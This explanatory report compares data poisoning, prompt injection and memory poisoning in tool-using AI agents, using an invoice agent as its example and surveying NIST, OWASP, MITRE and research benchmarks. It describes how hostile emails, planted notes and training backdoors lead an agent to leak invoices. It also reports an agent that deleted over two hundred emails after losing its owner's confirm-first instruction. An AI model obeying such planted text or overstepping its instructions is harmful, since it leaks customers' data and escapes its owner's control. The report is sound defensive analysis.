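# Data poisoning, prompt injection and memory poisoning in deployed AI agents: how they differ and which controls fit each

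## How a deployed agent learns, reads and remembers

An AI agent here means a language model connected to tools, so that it can send mail, run code or make payments as well as answer questions. An attacker can plant text in the model's training data (data poisoning), in a web page or email that the agent reads during a task (prompt injection), or in the notes that the agent keeps between tasks (memory poisoning).

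Security bodies and researchers disagree about whether data poisoning, prompt injection and memory poisoning are three threats or one weakness with three points of entry. For anyone who deploys an agent, the answer determines which defences to pay for and where to investigate when something goes wrong.

A company might use an agent to look up orders, read customer email, and prepare and send invoices. If the agent starts sending copies of the invoices to an outside address, leaking customer names, prices and payment details, the cause could be poisoned training data, a hostile email or a false entry in the agent's notes. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how text gets into an agent.

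### What training puts into the model

The language model inside an agent consists largely of numbers called weights, which are set during training. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, as its example of how training works. The developer first pre-trains the model on a very large quantity of raw internet text, much of it poor, only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of good answers. Finally, people compare answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

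Outside text can enter at any of these stages, but most of it enters at the start. NIST cites an estimate that training a model with 520 billion weights efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens. That is far more than any team could read, so developers scrape the text from a wide range of public sources. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the developer gets from it.

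The company that deploys an agent often has no part in this. NIST notes that different organisations frequently handle data collection, training, deployment and application building. The invoicing company has rented a finished model and has never seen the data it was trained on.

The weights of the agents discussed here stay fixed while the agents run, and change only when someone trains the model again. Some earlier systems worked differently. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself in real time from its conversations, and users corrupted it within a day. In their survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) see fixed weights as the main reason for giving agents a memory. Nobody can update the weights quickly, so an agent needs somewhere else to store what it learns if it is to adapt from one task to the next.

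### What the agent reads while it works

During a task, new information reaches the model through its context, which is all the text the model sees at one moment. The context holds the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or deployer), the user's request, any recalled memories, and the results of tool calls, such as emails, web pages or documents from a searchable collection. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. According to NIST, language models have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model can therefore follow a sentence in a customer's email as an instruction, even though the company meant the email only as data.

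A session is one task or conversation, and it begins with a fresh context. Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, this way. An email that the invoice agent reads in Monday's session does not affect Tuesday's session unless the agent opens it again or something from it was stored.

A larger context window, which lets the model take in more text at once, improves recall within a session but does not by itself keep anything for the next one, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026).

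### What the agent keeps

Long-term memory is a store that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions. OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent, describes a plain folder of text files, with one file for the user's preferences, one for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file for each day's notes. The software loads the preferences and lasting facts at the start of a session, and the agent can search the older notes when it needs them. The model remembers only what is saved to disk, and "there is no hidden state." Claude Code similarly loads instructions that people have written and notes that Claude has written for itself based on users' corrections and preferences. Anthropic says that Claude treats both as context rather than as enforced configuration, so a saved note influences the agent through the model's reading of it.

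Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide long-term memory by what it holds:

- Factual memory stores statements about the user or the surroundings, such as a customer's billing address or the company's payment terms.
- Experience memory records what the agent did in earlier tasks and how it turned out, for instance that a customer rejected an invoice without an order number.
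- Procedural memory stores sequences of steps that the agent can load and follow, such as a routine for issuing the month's invoices.

The boundaries are not settled. Hu and colleagues treat reusable procedures as part of experience. Dash and colleagues put them in a separate category because a procedure directly governs what the agent does next, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning.

### One session from start to finish

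Suppose a manager at the company asks the agent to send a customer the March invoice. Before the model does any work, the surrounding software searches the memory store for relevant entries and finds a note that this customer wants its order number in the subject line.

The software then assembles a context from the system prompt, the note and the manager's request, and runs the model on it. The model only produces text, but that text can name a tool, such as a lookup in the order database, and the values to use with it. The software carries out the lookup, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. NIST uses the word "agent" for software that works this way, repeatedly prompting a model, processing the output and feeding the results into the next prompt. In this session, the order number is missing from the database, so the second pass leads to a search of the mailbox, and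 the third opens the customer's latest email.

Once the model has the number, it calls the mail tool, which sends the invoice. This call works the same way as the lookup, but an email to a customer is hard to take back.

Finally, the memory system takes the record of the session and writes to memory whatever seems useful for later, such as the fact that the customer's accounts office has moved. The saved entry may be worded differently from the email it came from. Some memory systems extract short facts, others build linked notes or a graph of relations between people, companies and things, and many use a language model to do the rewriting.

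Products differ in when they read and write memory. An OpenClaw agent can search its notes during a task, and its software prompts it to save important points before a long conversation is cut down to a summary. An agent can also save something when explicitly asked to remember it.

### The same cycle in symbols

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks that pass through memory, set out this cycle of retrieving, interacting and writing in a compact notation. With a line for training in front, and the steps within a session gathered together, it comes to four statements:

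θ = Train(D)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

aₜ = π(θ, xₜ, cₜ, oₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| D | Training data | Web text and example answers that the model's developer collected |
| Train | The training process | Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| θ (theta) | The weights | The numbers inside the rented model |
| t | The number of the session | This is, say, the fortieth task |
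| xₜ | The user's request in session t | "Send the March invoice" |
| Mₜ₋₁ | Long-term memory as the previous session left it | All notes up to the thirty-ninth task |
| ρ (rho) | Retrieval, which selects entries from memory | The search through the notes |
| cₜ | Recalled context | The note about the order number |
| oₜ | Observations, the content that tools return | The order record and the customer's email |
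| π (pi) | The rule that turns all of this into actions | The model and the software that runs it |
| aₜ | The agent's actions | The lookups and the outgoing invoice |
| τₜ (tau) | The record of the session: request, actions, observations and final reply | The log of the fortieth task |
| U | The update, which turns the record into stored entries | The note-taking at the end |
| Mₜ | Long-term memory after session t | The notes available to the forty-first task |

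Actions and observations alternate. Each action brings back an observation, and the next action depends on everything before it, so aₜ and oₜ each stand for a series. The system prompt has no symbol because it stays the same from session to session. Retrieval can also be simpler than ρ suggests. When OpenClaw loads its file of lasting facts at the start of a session, it does so regardless of the request.

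The third statement contains no M because memory affects the agent's actions only through cₜ, the part of memory that retrieval has placed in the context. Both sides of the dispute build on this. Those who see a single failure stress that a poisoned note and a poisoned web page both reach the same model as text in its context. The other side sees separate threats because the note comes from the agent's own store, in a session where the attacker's page or email may be absent.

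The four statements describe agents that store memories as discrete units outside the model, usually as text, which Hu and colleagues find is the most common form of agent memory. Hu and colleagues also describe research systems that keep memories in the model's parameters or hidden states. Lin and colleagues discuss one such system, MemT-1.0, which records each update in a matrix of numbers without changing the trained weights. In these systems, a memory can affect the agent without ever appearing as readable text.

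### Three attacks on the invoice agent

Yang and colleagues express an attacker's aim as a yes-or-no test, ψ (psi), on the record of a session. For the invoice agent, ψ(τₜ) equals 1 if a copy of an invoice went to the outside address during session t, and 0 otherwise. The aim is the same in all three attacks, but the attacker changes a different quantity in each.

Data poisoning changes D. Long before the company rents its model, the attacker plants examples in text that the developer will collect, or in a dataset for fine-tuning office assistants. The examples tie some unremarkable feature of an invoice, such as a certain phrase in the payment terms, to sending a copy to the attacker's address. Training on the altered data gives altered weights, and every agent that runs on those weights inherits the behaviour. Because the behaviour appears only when a trigger is present, here the phrase,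 it counts as a backdoor. On most days the agent works normally. When the phrase turns up, the copy goes out, and someone who read through the whole context afterwards would find no instruction to send it. (NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for an attacker who modifies the model itself instead of its training data.)

Prompt injection changes the agent's observation, oₜ. For example, an attacker writing as a customer emails the company an ordinary question about a bill and, further down, includes a line that tells the agent to copy the invoice to an outside address. When the agent opens the email, the observation becomes oₜ ∥ p in the notation of Yang and colleagues, where p is the attacker's text and ∥ means that it directly follows the genuine content. The model's weights and the agent's stored notes don't change. If the model follows the line, one invoice leaks, but the next session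 is unaffected unless the agent opens the same email again. This is indirect injection, because the attacker's text is in content that the agent reads. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the request, xₜ.

Memory poisoning changes the memory store M, which Yang and colleagues explain with an invoice case. The attacker's email now presents the copying as a user preference for forwarding outgoing invoices to a given address. When the session ends, the update U condenses the record and saves the preference with the day's other notes. Three weeks later, the manager asks for an invoice to a different customer. Retrieval brings up the note and the agent follows it, although the email is no longer in the context. This can happen again with later invoices as long as the note stays in the store and retrieval keeps finding it.

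In this last version, the attacker needs two things to happen. A poisoned entry must end up in memory (write success), and the agent must then carry out the attacker's aim in a later session (later-session effect). Write success doesn't guarantee any effect, because the agent may save the false preference without leaking anything that day, and retrieval may never select the saved entry. Dash and colleagues measure write success, counting an attack as successful if the store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Yang and colleagues measure later behaviour by applying ψ only to sessions after the one in which the agent read the hostile text.

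Both groups exclude attackers who have access to the store and could edit M directly. The attackers they consider can only place text where the agent will come across it in ordinary work, such as in a document, a message or a web page. Under that assumption, memory poisoning begins as a change to oₜ, just as prompt injection does, and the agent's own update step then carries the change into M.

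## The case for three separate threats

People who treat the three attacks as separate threats accept that one hostile email can start either a prompt injection or a memory poisoning. They distinguish the attacks by what the attacker has changed by the time the damage happens, who could have noticed the change, and what the victim then has to repair. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, gives memory attacks their own entry. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of that entry, says the core issue is an agent that takes in untrusted text and "carries it forward".

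The co-lead's example is MemoryTrap, a weakness that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copies a hostile software project from the internet and lets the agent help with it. The agent suggests installing some missing packages, and the developer agrees. The hostile payload then reaches the agent's long-term memory and its global hooks (scripts that the tool runs automatically at set points). From there it can affect sessions in other projects, even after a restart. Someone who examined only one of those later sessions would not find the hostile project in it. Anthropic fixed the weakness by no longer placing user memories in the system prompt, where they had carried unusual authority, from Claude Code version 2.1.50 onward.

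### How the standard lists divide the ground

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes a major distinction between attacks on training and attacks on a model in use. It also sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control over some of the training data. Direct prompt injection requires only query access, the ability to send the model requests. Indirect injection requires "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read while it runs.

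The taxonomy's index has no entry for memory poisoning, and NIST mentions memory only as a feature that some agents have. By NIST's criteria, the email that plants a false preference in the invoice agent's notes is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls something the model reads. The taxonomy therefore supports a firm distinction between attacks during training and attacks during use, but not a third category for memory poisoning.

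MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry AML.T0080, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, covers attackers who manipulate an agent's context to change its behaviour persistently. They can do this by getting the model to save instructions or preferences to memory, or by relying on the model to reread earlier messages in a conversation thread. Security companies often cite the entry as "memory poisoning", which is narrower than the official name. Prompt injection has a separate entry, AML.T0051.

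ATLAS groups techniques by the purpose they serve for the attacker, so a single attack can fall under several purposes. Microsoft applied the catalogue to a real campaign in which companies hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft classed the prefilled request as prompt injection, under Execution, and the entry saved in the assistant's memory as context poisoning, under Persistence.

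Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. These are counts of attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could not reproduce several behaviours reported earlier.

OWASP spreads the three attacks over two lists. The August 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications lists prompt injection as LLM01 and data and model poisoning as LLM05. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, which lists "Memory and Context Poisoning" as ASI06. The agentic list also separates memory from ordinary input. Its first entry, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers attackers who change an agent's goals through its natural-language input, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival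 Guide*.

The two lists are meant to work together. Cyber Security News reports that the 2026 edition of the LLM list distinguishes an "LLM as a component" from an "LLM as an actor". Teams whose model has tools, persistent memory and permission to take actions should use both. Respan, a software vendor, adds that many real incidents straddle the two lists.

OWASP thus comes closest to a three-way division, but its categories are working tools for security teams and don't establish that the attacks have separate causes. OWASP ranks the entries using both a vote and incident data, which it says "parted ways in specific, useful places" (quoted by Invicti).

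### Six criteria

None of these bodies gives a complete test for telling the three attacks apart. NIST divides attacks by timing and access, while OWASP's memory entry depends on persistence. These properties and the questions a deployer would ask during an investigation together give six criteria.

| Criterion | Data poisoning | Prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The weights, through the training data | The context of a session | Entries in long-term memory |
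| Who can write to it | Anyone whose text the developer collects for training | Users, and anyone whose emails, pages or files the agent reads | Anyone whose text the agent reads and then saves |
| When it is planted and when it acts | Before the model's release; whenever the trigger appears | Before or during a session; in the session that reads it | In one session; in later sessions that retrieve the entry |
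| How long it lasts | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | As long as the text remains in the context | Until someone deletes or corrects the entry |
| Who can inspect it | The developer can search the data, but nobody can read a backdoor off the weights | Anyone with the full record of the session | Anyone with access to the store, often the deployer or the user |
| What removes it | Retraining, or a different model | A fresh session, and removal of the hostile source | Deletion of the entry and of anything the agent derived from it |

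For the invoice agent, the three possible causes differ on the first two criteria. If the cause is a backdoor, the attacker altered the rented model, changed nothing on the company's premises, and may never have heard of the company. If the cause is an injection, the altered object is an email in the company's own mailbox, which anyone who knew the address could have sent. If the cause is a false preference in the agent's notes, the attacker needed no more access than for an injection, but the agent must also have saved the preference.

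The timing of an attack determines which records matter. Suppose the company discovers on 24 March that a copy of an invoice went out that morning. If a prompt injection caused it, the hostile email is among the items the agent read that day. If the agent was following a false preference stored in memory, the email may date from 3 March, and the agent may have read it in a session that a different employee started. tianpan.co's *Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) says the points of entry and execution are "separated in time and context", and argues that this makes memory poisoning qualitatively worse than prompt injection. A backdoor may have been planted before the company signed its contract with the model provider, and the only clue in the records from 24 March is the trigger phrase.

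Data poisoning and memory poisoning therefore both involve a delay between planting and effect, but they differ in how easily the company can inspect and repair the damage. If the agent stores its notes as text, an employee can find the false preference by reading them and delete it in a minute. Microsoft says that most AI assistants let users view their stored memories, and Microsoft 365 Copilot lets them remove entries one by one. Data poisoning affects the model's weights, which are much harder to check. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to audit weights for hidden weaknesses in the way they can often audit open-source software. It also cites research in which backdoors survived further fine-tuning and safety training.

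Each threat also needs a different repair. Deleting the false preference does not remove a backdoor, and replacing the model leaves the preference in place for the new model to read. Starting a new session removes an injected email but not the backdoor or the false preference. This is the most practical argument for keeping three names, since a company that misidentifies the threat may do a lot of work and still leak invoices.

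### From criteria to controls

Each attack needs a check at the place where it enters, because a check can only examine what passes through it. For training data, NIST describes a scheme in which the publisher of a dataset also publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the material at each web address. A developer who downloads the material later can use the hash to confirm that nobody has replaced it. This check does not examine an email that reaches the invoicing company a year after training ended.

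An input detector on the mailbox has the opposite limitation, because it examines the email but not the weights. It could have caught the false preference when the email arrived, but by the time the preference takes effect three weeks later, the day's incoming mail may be harmless. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* claims that standard injection controls don't catch memory attacks. Experiments support the weaker claim that detectors miss many of them. Schneider, in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, argues on similar grounds that injection defences alone will not stop an attack that persists after the session ends.

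PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* recommends protecting the memory store by checking the content of every write, separating memory for each user and customer organisation, and scoring entries by provenance, the record of where they came from. It also recommends letting unverified entries lose influence over time and having a person review risky recalls. These measures require distinct entries, which a model's weights don't have. PointGuard AI sells software that inspects memory writes, so its list is better evidence of which controls can be applied to memory than of how well they work.

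Lack of control over training data is another reason to treat its poisoning as a separate threat. A company that rents its model had no part in training it, and even the developer has limited knowledge of the data. NIST notes that in most cases no single entity controls all the data behind a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build), and that few developers publish key details about their sources. The invoicing company can't filter that data, but it can choose its supplier, test the model and limit what the agent may do.

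The ownership argument is much weaker for separating runtime from memory. If the notes are a folder of text files, as in OpenClaw, the same two engineers at a small company might look after both the notes and the mailbox connection. A larger company might rent its memory system from a supplier or give it to a separate team, but the three bodies' lists don't show how often this happens. Ownership alone is therefore a good reason to count two threats, but a reason to count a third only where a different team or supplier runs the memory system.

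A single detector placed immediately before the model would scan both the day's emails and any recalled notes, because both enter the context. But a malicious note would be harder to detect. An email visibly comes from an outsider, whereas a note containing the instruction "forward outgoing invoices to this address" looks like something the manager once asked for, unless the memory system has recorded its source. The main reason to treat memory separately is therefore that saving a stranger's text can make it part of the agent's own records.

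### Does an injection end with the session?

A popular rule separates prompt injection from memory poisoning only by whether the attack outlasts the session. Vectorize, using the OWASP categories, says that prompt injection (LLM01) resets when the session closes, while memory poisoning (ASI06) can execute days or weeks after the initial write.

The rule holds for the context, which starts over with each session. If an invoice copy goes out on a day when the mail contains no hostile text, anyone investigating the leak has a good reason to check the notes.

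But ending a session clears only the context. The hostile email is still in the mailbox, and a hostile web page is still online. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, another MITRE ATLAS entry (AML.T0099), describes attackers who place content where an agent's tools will retrieve it, sometimes tailoring it so that common queries will often return it. If such a file were in the invoicing company's shared folder and the agent consulted it for every invoice, invoices could leak for months even with long-term memory switched off, because each reading of the file would be a new injection.

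An injection can also outlast its session by spreading. NIST describes an email that instructs the model reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. The attack then continues in other people's mailboxes after the first session ends.

The official categories don't follow the rule either. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition of the LLM list expanded LLM01 to include memory persistence, so OWASP now also counts an injection that survives in memory as prompt injection. Conversely, some of what the lists call context poisoning can end with the conversation. MITRE's entry includes earlier messages in a single thread, and Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained* names context-window saturation as one of three main routes for ASI06. In that attack, the attacker's content fills the model's context and displaces legitimate content. This can happen within one session and leave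 nothing stored.

Hostile text remains dangerous for as long as the agent might read it again. Text that exists only in the context is dangerous until the session ends. How long an email or a shared file stays dangerous depends on how often the agent opens it, and for a saved note, it depends on retrieval. Memory still differs from the shared folder in that the agent's own software makes the lasting copy. The company can therefore add a check at that step, but it cannot control what a stranger writes in an email.

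### One document under several headings

The lists disagree most about retrieval stores, the searchable collections of documents that many agents consult. Suppose the invoicing company keeps its customers' contract terms in one, and an attacker gets in a document saying that a copy of every invoice must go to an outside address.

A security team could file the same planted document as prompt injection, memory poisoning or data poisoning, depending on which list it uses. NIST classifies the poisoning of a knowledge base as indirect prompt injection. MITRE's entry on tool data poisoning also fits the document. The OWASP agentic list puts it under ASI06, which covers retrieval stores, memory and context windows together, according to a summary by Palo Alto Networks. In the OWASP LLM list, it could fall under LLM05, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes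 as covering manipulated "embedding data" along with training data. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and search software compares them to find relevant documents.) It could also fall under that list's separate category for vector and embedding weaknesses, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports.

Cyber Security News reports that an appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps each risk to the agentic list and to ATLAS, which helps teams translate between the names. The six criteria are more useful for deciding what to do. The planted document doesn't change the model's weights, so retraining wouldn't help. Like a false note, it can act in many sessions, and the company can find and delete it. But it didn't enter through the agent's note-taking, so checking what the agent saves wouldn't have caught it. The company would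 need to control who can add documents to the collection. A supplier's promise of protection against "memory poisoning" may or may not include that control, so a buyer has to ask which stores the product covers.

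## The case for one underlying failure

A single planted document can fit more than one attack category if the categories name different places in an agent where an attacker exploits the same weakness. The view that there is one underlying failure has two versions. In the narrower version, memory poisoning is prompt injection that the agent has stored, and data poisoning remains a separate problem. The broader version includes data poisoning, because in all three attacks text from an untrusted source gains authority it should not have.

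### Injection that the agent has stored

The way researchers set up memory experiments supports the narrower version. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues let the attacker append text once, to one tool result. The attacker can't touch the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result. They describe this setup as a model of indirect prompt injection. Any lasting effect comes from the agent's own note-taking, so an attacker could send the same email whether the target is one invoice or every future invoice.

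*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the lasting kind "cross-session stored prompt injection" and divides it into four stages. The hostile email enters a session (injection), and the agent saves something derived from it (persistence). A later session loads the saved text into the context (incorporation), and the text changes what the agent does (activation). The saved version may be a summary or a paraphrase, as long as the attacker's influence survives.

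Xie and colleagues treat "memory poisoning" and "stored injection" as compatible labels. "Memory poisoning" names the component that the attacker corrupted, while "stored injection" describes the whole course of the attack, which may also run through a workspace file or an application's database. Both direct and indirect injection can take this course.

To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built 486 cases around an agent similar to OpenClaw, working in online shopping, travel and finance. They gave the agent an adversarial request, ended the session, discarded the conversation and opened a new session with a harmless request. The attack succeeded in 41.9% of attempts on average across five models. Results varied little among the three domains but a great deal with where the text was stored. Text that the software always loads reached the new session's context every time, while text that had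 to be retrieved reached it about half the time.

The co-lead of OWASP's memory entry defends the separate categories but, writing for the OWASP GenAI Security Project, calls MemoryTrap "persistent prompt injection". The subtitle of *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with memory, also includes the phrase "cross-session prompt injection".

But MemoryTrap only partly fits the narrower version. According to Cisco, the package that the developer agreed to install ran a script that overwrote the agent's memory files; the model did not read a hostile sentence and decide to save it. Xie and colleagues' definition leaves out attackers who write to the store directly, as this script did. Only the later half of MemoryTrap, when the model read and followed the planted notes, resembles an injection. The narrower version therefore accounts for poison that arrives through the agent's own note-taking,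 but not for every way of corrupting a memory file.

### The comparison with cross-site scripting

Xie and colleagues base their model on cross-site scripting (XSS), a long-known weakness of websites. An attacker gets a site to deliver a hostile script to someone else's browser, which runs the script as though it belonged to the site. In the reflected form, the attacker puts the script in a link. When a victim clicks the link, the site copies the script into the page it returns, for example in a message that a search found nothing, and the browser runs it. In the stored form, the attacker posts the script as a product review, which the site saves and sends to every later visitor.

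A hostile email that works only in the session where the agent reads it resembles reflected XSS, and a false preference in the agent's notes resembles stored XSS. The comparison supports the narrower version because web developers can fix both forms the same way. The site encodes outside text before putting it on a page, whether the text came from a link or from the site's own database, so the browser displays the characters instead of running them.

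Language models have no equivalent of that repair. A browser follows a fixed grammar that determines where a script begins, but almost any sentence in a model's context can work as an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) raises the same objection to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, a related web attack in which outside text becomes part of a database command. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defences, such as marking some text as data, as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that inherently lacks one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the centre's view that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

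The comparison also makes the attack look more automatic than it is, because a browser normally runs a stored script whenever it loads the page, whereas a saved memory may never take effect. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, planted a fake compliance memo that told agents to forward outgoing email to an outside address. When the task in the final session was only to write a draft, GPT-5.4 leaked nothing in 40 runs, but it also sent almost no email. When Leong supplied the content and asked the model to send it, the model leaked it in all 20 runs. A session without a leak is therefore weak evidence that a stored instruction is harmless, since the next user may ask for something different.

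### A false fact contains no instruction

Unlike a hostile script, a false memory can do harm without containing any instructions. Suppose an attacker's email states that a customer's accounts office has a new address, and the agent saves this as a fact. When a manager later asks the agent to send that customer's invoice, the agent sends it to the attacker. If prompt injection means text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, it is hard to find such an instruction in this email.

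Xie and colleagues answer by including false facts among the things a stored injection can plant. In their tests, false facts succeeded most often, achieving the attacker's aim in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. They argue that an agent readily accepts a fact as background knowledge, whereas a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses.

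The figures show that a false fact can pass through the same four stages as a command, but that doesn't make it a command. Xie and colleagues themselves introduce prompt injection as adversarial *instructions* that a model mistakes for directives. Stretching the term to cover any hostile statement creates a practical problem, because a detector built to find commands may not flag a false change of address. Lin and colleagues cite research in which plain false assertions evaded content screening.

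*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) already presents the broader version of the view, which does not depend on finding an instruction. It locates the harm in "an unauthorized authority upgrade, not a malicious token sequence". The new address is dangerous because the agent treats a stranger's claim as something the company knows.

### How text gains authority

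The broader version describes all three attacks on the invoicing company as outside text being given more authority than it should have. In a prompt injection, the agent follows a line in a customer's email as if it came from the manager. In memory poisoning, the agent treats the line as part of the company's own records. In data poisoning, a stranger's web page helps shape the model on which every later decision depends.

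Raghavan and Schneier (2025) make this broad case in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*. They describe an agent as observing, orienting, deciding and acting in a loop. The version on Schneier on Security lists prompt injection as a risk to observation and training data poisoning as a risk to orientation, and warns that a compromise can persist in conversation history. They conclude that agents need new systems to protect the integrity of input, processing and output. Because the model has no separate channel for instructions, the software around it has to track where each input came from.

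The Cisco researcher Idan Habler calls the failure in memory "trust laundering". In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, he describes untrusted data being mixed with trusted data and then used as a shared input. The mixture looks like normal reasoning, which makes it hard to trace. Agents that share memories pass on trust as well as data, so an agent that reads another agent's notes inherits whatever that agent picked up. Habler recommends recording where every memory came from, giving memories expiry dates and requiring explicit authorisation.

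Xu and colleagues show how a single rewrite can make outside content look like it came from the user. In their example, a web page suggests resuming a particular workflow for future monitoring jobs, and the note-taking model records it as the user's workflow, so in the next task it looks like the user's own habit. They tested six open models as note-takers on tasks adapted from an existing injection benchmark. In between 95.8% and 100% of cases, the resulting memory presented outside content as user history, workflow support or something close to a confirmation. This happened even where few of the attacks went on to succeed. The models were told to write helpful memories but not to track trust, so the figures describe systems that keep no record of sources.

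The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose is a rule that rewriting may preserve information but must never raise its authority:

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q) }

Here q is one claim in a memory entry, such as a recipient's address, and supp(q) is the set of observations that support it. The claim gets no more authority than the least trusted observation in that set, unless the platform has recorded a user's confirmation for that kind of action and target. If a note combines the manager's preference for order numbers in the subject line with an address from a stranger's email, the preference keeps the manager's authority and the address gets the stranger's. The agent can still mention the address, but it cannot send an invoice there based on the note alone.

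Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that the software must fix the source label when it writes the entry, because an attacker can manipulate anything that it might examine later. Louck identifies three ways to launder an origin:

- The agent summarises hostile text in its own words.
- A trusted tool returns text that the attacker controls.
- The attacker plants the same claim in several places to fake agreement.

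Louck calls a defence malleable if any of these can raise the authority it gives an entry. Louck used a program to check every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Defences that relied on an entry's wording, or on a record of its origin that rewriting can break, always allowed an attack. In the attack, hostile text enters memory, and the agent paraphrases it and then acts on the paraphrase. A rule tied to the original source held in all 3,270 reachable states. It lets an untrusted claim support an action only if two independent trusted sources back the claim or the user authorises that exact action.

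Everything then depends on correct labels, which Louck explicitly assumes. MemoryTrap shows how that assumption could fail. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user's account on the machine as fully trusted, including any scripts that run under it. A memory system that labelled entries by account would have recorded the installer's text as the user's own.

Lin and colleagues trace memory poisoning through six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and deletion or rollback. A poisoned entry can gain authority along the way, for instance when the agent distils it into a general lesson that ranks higher in later searches. They want every entry to have an authenticated source and a record that traces it back through each summary and merger. They only partly support the single-failure view, because they agree that provenance matters but argue that lasting memory creates a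 qualitatively different threat from hostile input.

An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker present. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when the software condensed its context, and it then deleted over two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review. The paper classes this as an ordinary internal error, distinct from poisoning and injection. A source label would not have been enough to prevent it, since the lost instruction came from the owner. The system must record who supplied a claim and also preserve what that person allowed.

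### Weights have no sources to inspect

Data poisoning is the hardest case for the broader version of the argument. A note or an email can be labeled with its source, but training turns a vast number of documents into weights, with no record of which documents shaped which weights. After training, the system no longer contains the hostile text, so an investigator could trace every email and note to its source and find nothing wrong.

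Supporters can answer that the developer gave the untrusted text its authority earlier, by accepting it for training, and that provenance checks belong at that stage. This preserves the single-failure explanation, but the invoicing company cannot carry out those checks itself.

They can also point to checks made at the moment of action, though these differ in what they would stop. Louck's procedure looks for untrusted memories that favour the value at stake, such as the recipient's address, and allows the action if it finds none, so an address that came from the model's weights would pass. Xu and colleagues' version requires a recorded user confirmation for any action with outside effects and treats missing records as grounds for caution, so it should stop an email to that address. The experiments don't test this, because both threat models assume an attacker who controls outside content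 but not training data. Even if the check worked, the backdoor would remain in the model and could distort any answer that involves no action.

### The questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about words, but five questions of fact affect what a deployer should do.

- Can anyone find poison in a model's weights? If developers could reliably locate and remove a backdoor, they could treat it much like a false note. If they can't, data poisoning needs its own controls before training, whatever it has in common with the other attacks.
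- Can an agent read hostile text safely? A method that worked for any text in the context would protect against commands in emails and in notes alike, which would favour the narrower version. False facts would remain a problem.
- Do injection defences cover memory writes? Four open detectors that Xie and colleagues tested flagged at most 14.8% of attacks when the hostile text first arrived. This could mean that memory needs separate protection, or simply that the detectors are poor at catching injections. Gadgil and Sunku (2026), in *Bad Memory*, found it difficult to make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex overwrite their memory files through untrusted content, although instructions already planted in the files could work.
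- How much does persistence add? A saved instruction that works once is little worse than a second hostile email. One that works for months justifies separate monitoring and clean-up, and Yang and colleagues found that the effect on later sessions varies widely between memory systems.
- Do the boundaries hold in production? An experiment usually gives the attacker one route, while MemoryTrap went from an installation script to stored notes and from there into the system prompt. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines how condensing a long conversation can launder a request within a single session, before long-term memory is involved. If attacks often cross these boundaries, a team that watches only one of them will lose the trail.

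## Can poisoned training data be kept out or removed?

In some laboratory cases, researchers can find and remove a backdoor in a model's weights, but usually only when they already know the trigger or what the attacker wanted the model to do. Keeping poisoned examples out of the training data is also hard, because an attacker may need very few of them.

### How a few examples plant a backdoor

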